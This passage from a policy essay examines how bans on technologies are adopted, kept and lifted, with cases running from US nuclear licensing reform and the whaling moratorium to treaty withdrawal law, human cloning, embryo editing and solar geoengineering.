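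*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, breaks the cost of American nuclear plants into components and examines why each one rose. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. Even when companies repeated a design, later plants tended to cost more than the first.

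Soft costs are hard to assign to a cause. A rule that requires an inspector to sign for every weld adds to the supervision bill, so regulation may have caused part of this increase. The team's result for the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, is easier to interpret. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Much of the rest came from slow work on site. At recent plants, workers produced as little as one-thirteenth of the hourly output the industry had expected. Some skills had been lost during the long gap in construction. An estimate that regulation alone raised costs tenfold looks too high.

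Utilities also had reasons unrelated to construction to stop ordering reactors. American demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew far more slowly afterwards. Companies that had planned for rapid growth had too many plants on order, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The collapse in orders was therefore well under way before Three Mile Island. Coal was cheap in the 1980s, and from about 2008 shale gas undercut the new reactors that utilities had begun to consider.

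High interest rates also made plants more expensive. If a utility spends $1 billion in equal yearly instalments over six years and pays 5 percent interest, the plant costs about $1.13 billion by the time it opens. Over twelve years at 12 percent, it costs about $2 billion. Interest cannot explain the increase in overnight costs, which exclude it. But it made delays more expensive whenever a new rule forced builders to stop and redo their work, so regulation and interest rates are not entirely rival explanations.

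Nuclear power is therefore a weaker example of a de facto ban than critics of regulation suggest. Regulation raised costs substantially, but at a time when utilities needed few new plants and had cheaper ways to make electricity. If demand had kept growing at 7 percent a year, utilities would have had a much stronger reason to fight the rules.

### Whether the ratchet has reversed

Demand for electricity is growing again, partly because of AI data centres, and the rules have started to loosen. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. This addresses the asymmetry by making it part of the agency's job to consider the benefits lost when it refuses approval.

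President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its rules within 18 months and to take no more than 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors. In the agency's *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the order "the catalyst" for a large set of new rules.

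Several of these are in place. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published Part 53, a licensing framework Congress had asked for in 2019. The older rules assumed that reactors would be cooled with ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. The NRC says they won't have to under Part 53. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect in May. In October the agency finished a rule that lets companies support an application with test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain how a commercial plant would differ from the test reactor. Newsroom America also reported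 that another October rule is meant to settle most disputes over licences in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

The most important changes are still proposals. On 1 July the NRC proposed two rules, one to remove ALARA from its regulations and the other to broadly reform reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). In March, officials still expected to meet the order's deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September the schedule for the final versions of both rules had slipped to February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

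The ALARA proposal would replace the duty to keep reducing doses with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as a worker's likely dose approaches the limit. An operator well below the limit would have a clear point at which to stop reducing doses. The limits would stay, and so would the linear no-threshold model, even though the executive order said it lacked a sound scientific basis. The NRC also wants to loosen a related standard, which requires plants to keep their radioactive emissions low enough that a hypothetical person living at the boundary would receive no more than 10 millirem a year. The new maximum would be 25 millirem, compared with a general limit for the public of 100.

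Loosening one rule may create pressure to tighten another. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that workers' doses had stayed far below the 5-rem limit while ALARA was in force, and that without it the United States might need to move towards the stricter international limit. The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low even without ALARA, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and hopes mainly to help companies designing small reactors.

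Strict safety regulation can be loosened, but in this case it took about half a century, a new source of demand, and pressure from both Congress and the president. There has not yet been a serious accident under the new rules, and earlier regulators tightened theirs after such accidents.

Construction has restarted on a small scale. Kairos Power began building Hermes, a demonstration reactor in Tennessee, in 2024, and TerraPower broke ground on a plant in Wyoming the same year. In 2025 the NRC cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which shut down in 2022, to return to operating status. These projects all began before the executive order, so they are better evidence of renewed demand than of the new rules' effects.

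Faster licensing will not determine whether reactors become affordable. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* points out that the licensing process the NRC introduced in 1989 produced only two working reactors in nearly forty years. Those reactors, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had their licences by early 2012. Their owners expected to spend about $14 billion and have both running by 2017, but they spent more than $30 billion and the second unit opened in 2024.

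## Rules that make a ban easier to adopt than to lift

Congress and the president could order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to loosen its rules because both have authority over it. No parliament has that authority over an international ban, so the member countries have to agree among themselves to change it, and their voting rules usually favour whatever is already in force.

Suppose that any change takes three-quarters of the votes. Supporters of a ban need 75 percent only on the day they adopt it. After that, opponents need 75 percent to lift it, so the ban survives until its support falls to 25 percent. If members are evenly split, they keep an existing ban but can't adopt a new one. Supporters can also choose when to hold the vote, such as in the months after a disaster, while opponents have to wait for support to fall by 50 points.

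### The whaling moratorium

The clearest case concerns an industry, commercial whaling, rather than a technology. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which governments set up in 1946 to manage whaling, voted to cut commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Abstentions don't count, so supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and had one to spare.

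The whaling moratorium set catch limits of zero for the first seasons "and thereafter", so it had no end date. The Commission promised to keep the decision under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale populations and consider other limits. But if members couldn't agree on a change, the limits stayed at zero. If the limits had instead expired in 1990, supporters would have needed three-quarters of the votes to renew them, so a little over a quarter of the members could have ended the moratorium.

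The Commission's scientists assessed several whale populations and devised a formula, the Revised Management Procedure, for calculating cautious catch limits from estimates of whale numbers and past catches. The Commission accepted the formula in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit. Members could not agree on how to inspect whaling ships, and some had come to oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were. The moratorium was originally a response to overhunting, but by the time scientists had a way to address that problem, much of the support for the moratorium rested on other reasons.

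Whether the original reason for the moratorium still holds depends on the species. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) credits the moratorium with helping some populations recover, but describes others as still critically depleted and also threatened by fishing gear, ship strikes and pollution. Separate catch limits for each population would fit the original purpose better than a zero limit for all.

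### A blocking quarter

The Commission now has 89 members, and all of them attended its meeting in Hobart this autumn, according to Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. If all 89 vote, the majority required makes a large difference to how many can keep the moratorium in place:

| Majority required | Votes needed to lift | Votes needed to block |
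|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 45 | 45 |
| Three-quarters (the actual rule) | 67 | 23 |
| Unanimity | 89 | 1 |

Twenty-four members of the European Union belong to the Whaling Commission, one more than is needed to block a change to the moratorium. The European Commission wants them to defend the moratorium together at the meetings of 2026, 2028 and 2030. Voting together, they can preserve it even if every other member opposes it. Pro-whaling governments could overcome this by recruiting new members. If seven joined and voted with all the current non-EU members, they would have 72 of 96 votes, exactly the three-quarters needed to lift the moratorium.

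Recruitment has shifted votes before. In 2006 a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" passed by 33 votes to 32, according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaign group's release published by Scoop. A declaration needs only a simple majority and has no legal effect. Lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 of the 65 votes, so its opponents were 16 short.

That is the best evidence that the voting rule has protected the moratorium from a majority, though the majority was only one vote. Since then the balance has shifted back. In 2024 members voted 37 to 12, just over three-quarters of the votes cast, for a resolution on commercial whaling that the EU had proposed in response to continued hunting, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. At Hobart, Antigua and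 Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling, but Alberts reports that Grenada withdrew it on the last day. The three-quarters rule may have saved the moratorium in 2006, but the moratorium now also has plenty of support.

The rule also makes new restraints harder to adopt. In 2024 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell one vote short of the required majority, according to Presseportal's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (2024). The proposal failed again in 2026. A high threshold therefore protects whatever rules are already in place, including a ban, but on its own it doesn't make a ban easier to adopt than to lift.

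### Leaving instead of lifting

Three countries that wanted to hunt whales commercially found ways out of the moratorium without winning a vote.

Norway avoided the commercial whaling ban by objecting to it. Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a new rule in time does not have to follow it. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union as objectors. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 as a member in good standing. Russia has also kept the Soviet objection.

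Iceland had missed its chance to object. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation stating that it did not accept the moratorium. Several members disputed whether a country could leave a treaty and return without the part it disliked, but the Commission narrowly let Iceland back in, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan took the longest route back to commercial whaling. It gave up its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under an exemption for scientific research, though the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to reopen some commercial hunting. Japan left the Commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next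 day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had relied on the research exemption.

These exits make it harder to say that the moratorium has lasted forty years. The rule is still in force, and the three countries now kill roughly a thousand whales a year or fewer, compared with tens of thousands a year worldwide in the 1960s. But demand for whale meat has also collapsed, so few governments have had much reason to leave. The exits may even have helped the rule survive, because Norway could ignore the moratorium without repealing it, and Japan's departure left the moratorium's opponents with one fewer vote and without their most determined organiser.

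### What treaty law allows

Most treaties have no commission that can rewrite them by vote. Where a treaty has no rule of its own, the default comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969. Three of its articles matter most here.

- Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty, or one party leave it, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time if all the parties consent.
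- Article 56 covers treaties with no clause on ending or leaving. A state can't withdraw from one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Where the right exists, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.
- Article 62 covers an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. A state can use it to leave only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

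Under Article 54, a single party can prevent the others from formally ending a treaty that has no other exit. Article 56 can also prevent a state from withdrawing on its own. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed.

Article 62 is a poor remedy for a ban whose danger has passed. If a technology turns out to be safe, the reason for the ban is gone, but the obligation not to build it stays the same. A state would therefore struggle to show that the change had transformed its obligation, as Article 62 requires. Courts are also reluctant to accept the argument. In 1997 Hungary told the International Court of Justice that new environmental knowledge, among other changes, justified ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build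 dams on the Danube. The court answered that such developments were not completely unforeseen, and that states could rely on changed circumstances only in exceptional cases.

A state can still break a treaty, and no court will send troops to stop it. But the legal default makes leaving more damaging to the state's reputation and more likely to provoke retaliation, so it matters most to governments that care about both.

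### How often states lock themselves in

States rarely leave themselves in North Korea's position. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos coded the terms of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn at random from the UN's treaty register. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that most had an end date. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and above 80 percent for economic ones, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016). *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 percent had a withdrawal clause and 19 percent had an escape clause, which lets a state set aside some obligations in special circumstances without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

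Koremenos argues that states choose short terms when they are unsure how an agreement will work out, because otherwise they would not sign at all. One example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which shared out export quotas for a limited period. African producers were growing fast and would not have accepted permanent quotas that favoured Brazil and Colombia. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The scheme ended when the problem that had brought the United States into it went away. An end date can also make a deal quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no end date.

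This is reassuring about treaties in general but less so about bans, because the sample includes food-aid deals and investment agreements, and the best-known prohibitions follow a different pattern. The conventions against biological weapons and landmines have no end date but do have a withdrawal clause, so a member can leave without ending the ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties that might serve as models for an AI agreement and finds none that states a test for ending the treaty altogether.

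### Antarctic mining after 2048

The ban on mining in Antarctica has one of the most elaborate exit procedures of any treaty. It does not expire in 2048, although news reports often claim that it does.

The ban is part of an environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which governments signed in 1991 and brought into force in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. For the first fifty years, only a unanimous decision of the consultative parties, the states with full voting rights in Antarctic affairs, can change that. From January 2048 any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol, and the threshold drops, though not by much:

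1. A majority of all parties must approve the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of the 26.
2. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including every one of the original 26.
3. To lift the mining ban, they must also have a binding legal regime in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

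Any of the 26 can therefore still block a change after 2048 by refusing to ratify it. The United States foresaw this and insisted on a right to withdraw. If the conference adopts an amendment that has not come into force within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A state that wanted to mine would first need enough support to get an amendment adopted, and even then it could hardly leave before 2053.

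States have given up little under the ban so far, because nobody has shown that mining under such conditions would be profitable. The ban is therefore strong evidence that states will write rules to protect a restraint for generations, but it provides almost no evidence about whether those rules would stop a government that badly wanted the minerals.

### Do expiry dates help?

An expiry date should reverse the advantage an existing ban has, because its supporters must win again each time it expires. American law on embryo research is a good test. In January 1996 Congress added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to a spending law, barring the Department of Health and Human Services from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The amendment lapses with each year's budget, but Congress has renewed it every year for three decades.

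Renewing the ban takes almost no effort, because the drafters of each spending bill start from the previous year's text. A member who wants the paragraph removed has to start a fight connected to abortion over a bill that funds too much else for Congress to let it fail easily. So although the ban formally expires every year, it continues unless somebody acts, much like the whaling moratorium. It also persists because many voters and legislators object to destroying embryos.

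The amendment's wording has remained, but officials and judges have narrowed its effect by reinterpreting it, which proved easier than getting Congress to remove it. In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that the amendment did not cover research on embryonic stem cells if someone else had paid to extract them, because the cells themselves are not embryos. President George W. Bush restricted funding to cell lines that already existed in August 2001, and President Obama removed that restriction in 2009. A federal appeals court upheld the funding in 2011. The amendment never applied to privately funded research.

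An expiry date can end a restraint even when most people support it. In 1994, Congress passed a federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles that would expire after ten years unless renewed. Renewing the ban required another bill, and none passed, so it ended in September 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a kind of expiry date. It came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which a conference was to decide its future by majority. But the treaty only allowed the conference to extend it, either for one or more fixed periods or indefinitely. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Whether an expiry date helps to end a restraint depends on what happens if the parties can't agree, and drafters can settle that in advance.

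### A halt with no rules

Nuclear testing shows how fragile a halt can be without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, and the United States and Britain offered to suspend their tests for a year once talks began in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Then all three countries did not test for almost three years while the talks dragged on.

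The countries observing the nuclear test moratorium had signed no agreement, so any of them could end it without anyone's vote or consent. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

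The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and has unlimited duration. It was a new agreement, since the 1958 halt had collapsed in 1961. It left underground tests legal, and countries carried out well over a thousand of them in the following decades. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 would prohibit those too, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In this case the rule of unanimity has kept a restraint out of force for thirty years.

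### When the threat changes

Countries can also abandon a ban because the danger they fear most has changed. The 1997 landmine treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which kill and maim civilians long after wars end. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving it, and on 1 April Finland said it planned to leave too. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and had used mines heavily in Ukraine. After their parliaments approved, they gave the required six months' notice, and all five had left by the end of February 2026.

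The five governments withdrew from the mine ban treaty because they judged that an invasion was now a worse risk than the mines, not because anyone had discovered that mines were safer than people thought in 1997. The treaty still binds more than 160 states, but the withdrawals have ended its restraint along most of Russia's border with the European Union, where armies are most likely to want mines.

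Ukraine had a stronger reason to leave but no quick legal way to do so. Under Article 20, if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension. Other members objected that Ukraine was still bound by the treaty.

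## Whether other countries break a ban or copy it

Many people expect a ban on any useful technology to fail as the landmine treaty did along Russia's border. They think countries that obey the ban will fall behind those that don't, and will eventually abandon the ban themselves.

### What a country gains by breaking a ban

Take two rival countries that have agreed to ban a technology. Each would gain 10 units by using it. Each country's use also exposes both of them to a danger that costs 8, because accidents cross borders. A country that abstains while its rival goes ahead loses another 4 in trade or military strength. The first country's results are then:

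| | Rival keeps the ban | Rival breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps the ban | 0 | −12 |
| First country breaks the ban | +2 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, the first country does better by breaking the ban. The rival has the same payoffs, so both break it and get −6, though both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If this model is accurate, bans last only where someone punishes defectors, and a permanent worldwide halt is very unlikely, since a single defector would end it.

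A country has no reason to be the first to break a ban if the danger to itself exceeds the gain. People who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone believe that AI is such a case, and a government that agreed with them would not want to break a ban on it. Countries are therefore most likely to break a ban when governments disagree about the danger, or when most of the harm falls on somebody else.

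### Rivalry as a guard against stagnation

Immanuel Kant made a version of this argument in 1784. He wrote that European states were so closely connected that none could slacken in its development "without losing power and influence in relation to the rest". Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, quotes the passage as an early form of a theory about why Europe grew rich.

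The British historian Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period", as quoted in Human Progress' *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, calls this Cardwell's law and explains it politically. New techniques threaten people who depend on the old ones, such as guild members, established firms and religious authorities. Sooner or later these groups gain enough influence over law and institutions to slow or stop innovation.

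Progress continued anyway, in Mokyr's view, because some other country always took over. Mokyr's 1993 essay in *Reason*, *Creative Forces*, compares the process to a relay race in which each society carries the torch for a short time. In *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (1994), Mokyr tested the idea with a simulation based on urn models, in which each random draw can change the odds of the next. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy inevitably stagnated and could not recover. A world of several competing economies escaped stagnation, even when each would have stagnated alone.

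Many European rulers wanted to suppress new ideas, but they could not agree on which ones. Mokyr describes the result as "a coordination failure in the suppression of innovation". An author whose book was banned in one state could have it printed in another and smuggled back. After the Sorbonne condemned a book by the philosopher Helvétius in 1758, he went to England and then Potsdam, and by 1765 he was back in France and in favour.

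The protection depends on countries deciding independently. If 20 countries decide separately, and each has a 90 percent chance of turning against some technology, the chance that all of them do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With 50 countries it is about half a percent. But if they all follow one leader, the chance is 90 percent however many countries there are.

Mokyr argued in the 1993 essay that free trade and the exchange of ideas were good for progress, but that a world with coordinated institutions and unified laws could lose technological progress altogether, because nobody would be left to take over if it stalled. He worried about the growing unity of Western Europe, although he allowed that a few large, competing blocs might be the best arrangement.

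The historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Mokyr concedes that Europe's rivalries led to wars that sometimes wiped out the gains, and that power was divided within states as well as between them, so it is hard to say which division mattered. Eighteenth-century India was also split among competing states and did not industrialise. Europe is only one case, and historians have long argued about why it industrialised.

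### Treasure ships and muskets

Discussions of restraint often cite two Asian examples in which a powerful state with few rivals supposedly gave up an advanced technology.

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets to Southeast Asia, India and eventually East Africa. Then the Ming court stopped sending them. According to Macmillan's *Zheng He’s Voyages*, a textbook account, officials complained that the voyages cost a lot and brought back little, and after 1474 the government took apart its remaining ships with three or more masts and used them for lumber.

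Historians disagree about how much the cost of the voyages explains their end. Some put more weight on the Mongol threat, which drew money and attention to the northern border. Others point to a struggle over the budget. The Yongle emperor had put palace eunuchs in charge of the fleets, paid for the voyages out of the treasury he shared with his ministers, and kept the income from trade. The ministers had to raise the money and got nothing back. When an eight-year-old inherited the throne in 1435, the ministers used their control of the court to cancel the voyages, dissolve the naval offices and take the treasuries away from the eunuchs.

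On any of these accounts, the court was not trying to suppress shipbuilding as a dangerous technology. Chinese seafaring continued, with private merchants taking over much of the trade. Until the court legalised private voyages in 1567, they often smuggled goods with the help of local officials.

The Ming case also complicates Mokyr's theory, because China had a dangerous rival. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor, who had been showing new interest in overseas trade, and the court turned its attention back to its land border, where ocean-going ships were no use against cavalry. Rivalry sustains the technologies that rivals compete with, but it may divert money from others.

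The second example is Japan's supposed retreat from firearms. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and had almost none for more than two hundred years. The story has been popular ever since, and Verfassungsblog lists a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns among successful restraints.

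Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) explains that the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons in 1588, including guns, but officials were mainly interested in swords, which distinguished warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops from animals. In part of the Kumamoto domain, the number they held rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, at about the time Perrin thought guns were disappearing. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors owned only 200.

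Japan largely stopped improving its guns because the country was at peace and the shoguns limited foreign contact, so nobody had a pressing reason to design a better musket. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the civil war of 1868 both sides were using imported rifles. This supports Mokyr's view that progress slows without rivals and resumes when they appear, though it is evidence about the effects of peace and isolation rather than of a ban.

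### Why regulators copy one another

The economist Robin Hanson expects countries to copy bans rather than break them. He begins his 2020 Overcoming Bias post *The World Forager Elite* with the claim that American attitudes and regulation killed nuclear power and held back aviation, and asks why none of the dozens of other countries went ahead and profited.

Hanson allows that nuclear power may be a special case. It is close to weapons technology, so the great powers may have pressured other countries, and few countries could afford to develop it on their own. But he finds similar rules in many fields where those reasons don't apply. Most countries copied the American system for allocating radio spectrum, which Hanson considers worse than the property rights it replaced. Almost all countries restrict prediction markets, where people bet on future events. China didn't defy the consensus against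 human cloning, though many observers expected it to.

Hanson's explanation is that elites around the world form a common opinion by talking to one another, then press their own authorities to follow it. Experts take part, but elites often overrule them or pick the dissenting experts they prefer. Regulators go along because they fear being blamed for departing from the consensus. He compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, then all go along because anyone who refused would lose status.

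The economist John Nye suggested another mechanism, which Hanson added to the post. When a technology is new, only a few countries can pursue it, and they write the first rules. By the time others can join in, those rules are standard and cautious regulators are reluctant to depart from them. Nuclear power may be an example. AI Impacts thinks American regulation held back nuclear research worldwide, and says that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. That is too strong if it means the detailed plans, but most new reactors do belong to water-cooled families developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

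In *Why Excess Regulation* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), Hanson asks why competition doesn't correct bad rules. He argues that competing firms adapt quickly and governments slowly, but governments influence firms far more than firms influence governments. This is partly because people treat firms' influence on government as corruption. Hanson traces strong central government to war, which rewarded societies that could tax and draft on a large scale. So the rivalry between states that Mokyr credits with protecting inventors may also have produced the strong governments that now restrain them.

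Hanson's main example of sudden agreement is the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2020, health authorities were planning to treat the virus like earlier ones, and within weeks most of the world had adopted lockdowns and masks. Hanson says no strong new evidence had appeared for the change. But hospitals in northern Italy filled up in those same weeks, and other governments could see what was coming. Policies also varied more than Hanson suggests. Sweden kept its restaurants and primary schools open, while China sealed off whole cities. One reader of the 2020 post offered a simpler explanation, that regulators everywhere adopt similar rules because they face similar accidents and similar pressure to prevent the next one.

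Blame can be added to the earlier table. Suppose the officials who decide lose 3 units whenever they do something different from the other country:

| | Rival keeps the ban | Rival breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps the ban | 0 | −15 |
| First country breaks the ban | −1 | −6 |

Each country now does best by doing whatever the other does, so a universal ban and universal use are both stable. A valuable enough technology would still tempt a country to break the ban. If it were worth 15 instead of 10, breaking the ban alone would bring +4 even after the blame.

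This fits Hanson's own observation that policy varies far more over time than between places. If countries keep a ban because they copy one another, no holdout keeps the technology going while the ban lasts. But a change of opinion can end the ban almost everywhere at once, which is encouraging for anyone worried about permanence. Europe's return to nuclear power looks a little like this. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy and Denmark began to reconsider their bans around the same time.

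The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought division into small states protected learning because "the contagion of popular opinion spreads not so easily from one place to another", as he wrote in a 1742 passage that Mokyr quotes. That reason now seems dated, since Hanson's theory implies that opinion now spreads very easily between places.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Less than a year later, nineteen European countries signed an agreement against human cloning. China and many other countries also banned it.

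Countries copied each other's bans on cloning babies, where almost nobody saw much to gain, but set their own rules on cloning embryos for medical research, where several hoped to lead. When the United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty, some governments wanted to ban all human cloning, and others wanted to keep cloning embryos for research. They settled for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity, which passed in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, China and South Korea, which all allowed the research, voted against it.

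The United States never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning, because Congress could not agree whether to ban the research as well. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists there or anywhere else. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and in 2018 Chinese scientists needed 79 cloned embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two live monkeys. Few doctors would try that with women and children, and a government would gain little if they succeeded. Companies do clone pets, cattle and polo ponies, because customers pay for them and fewer people object.

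Cloning therefore fits Hanson's account, but it is an easy case. Matthijs Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, lists conditions that made past restraint easier, including public aversion, an uncertain payoff with no profitable products along the way, and a single institution in control of the technology. Cloning babies met at least the first two. Maas thinks such conditions are weak or absent for AI.

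### Editing embryos

Heritable embryo editing, which makes genetic changes that a child can pass on, is a better test because many more people might want it. Parents could use it to avoid a serious inherited disease and perhaps one day to choose other traits.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third edited child was born later. The medical justification was weak, since clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus, and the edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people.

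Chinese authorities stopped He Jiankui's work, although on the defection theory China might have welcomed its lead. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's existing guidelines had already ruled out pregnancies with gene-edited embryos but carried no serious penalty. His breach of the international norm led China to change its criminal code in 2021 to provide for up to seven years in prison. Chinese scientists had been among the first to condemn the experiment, and the scandal embarrassed a government that wanted its researchers to be respected abroad.

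Scientists as well as governments called for a moratorium. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, proposed in *Nature* that countries forbid heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice and consulted others first. Governments never adopted the plan as a treaty. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. This is a small example of a temporary halt getting longer, though different groups made the two proposals.

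A survey published in 2020 found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for a trial through a provision in spending laws since 2015.

Private companies are now testing how firm the consensus is. Preventive, a San Francisco company that announced $30 million of funding in October 2025, says it will do only research until it can show that editing is safe. It reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Manhattan Genomics, also American, started the same year and aims to prevent inherited disease. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has talked about trials in Honduras. This is the mobility Mokyr describes, in which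 inventors look for a friendlier ruler. None of the three companies had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

Mitochondrial donation, a related technique, shows how a country can open up a forbidden field without causing a scandal. Doctors combine the parents' main genetic material with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, from another woman's egg. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, so a daughter can pass the change on to her children. The same American spending rule blocks the procedure, and in 2016 a New York doctor announced that he had got around it by treating a patient in Mexico. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015 after years of scientific review and public consultation, and a team in Newcastle reported the first eight babies in 2025. Australia changed its law in 2022, drawing on the British system. If Nye is right that first movers set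 the standard, a country can set it by permitting a technology as well as by banning it.

### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It would cost an estimated few billion dollars a year at first, which many governments could afford. A single country could therefore change the world's climate, and a hot country would have a strong reason to try as temperatures rise, but no government has done so.

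Competition puts less pressure on governments to cool the planet than to build a weapon. If one country cooled the planet, the others would get the cooling too, for better or worse, so they wouldn't fall behind by abstaining. The country that acted would also get the blame for the droughts and floods that followed, whether or not it had caused them.

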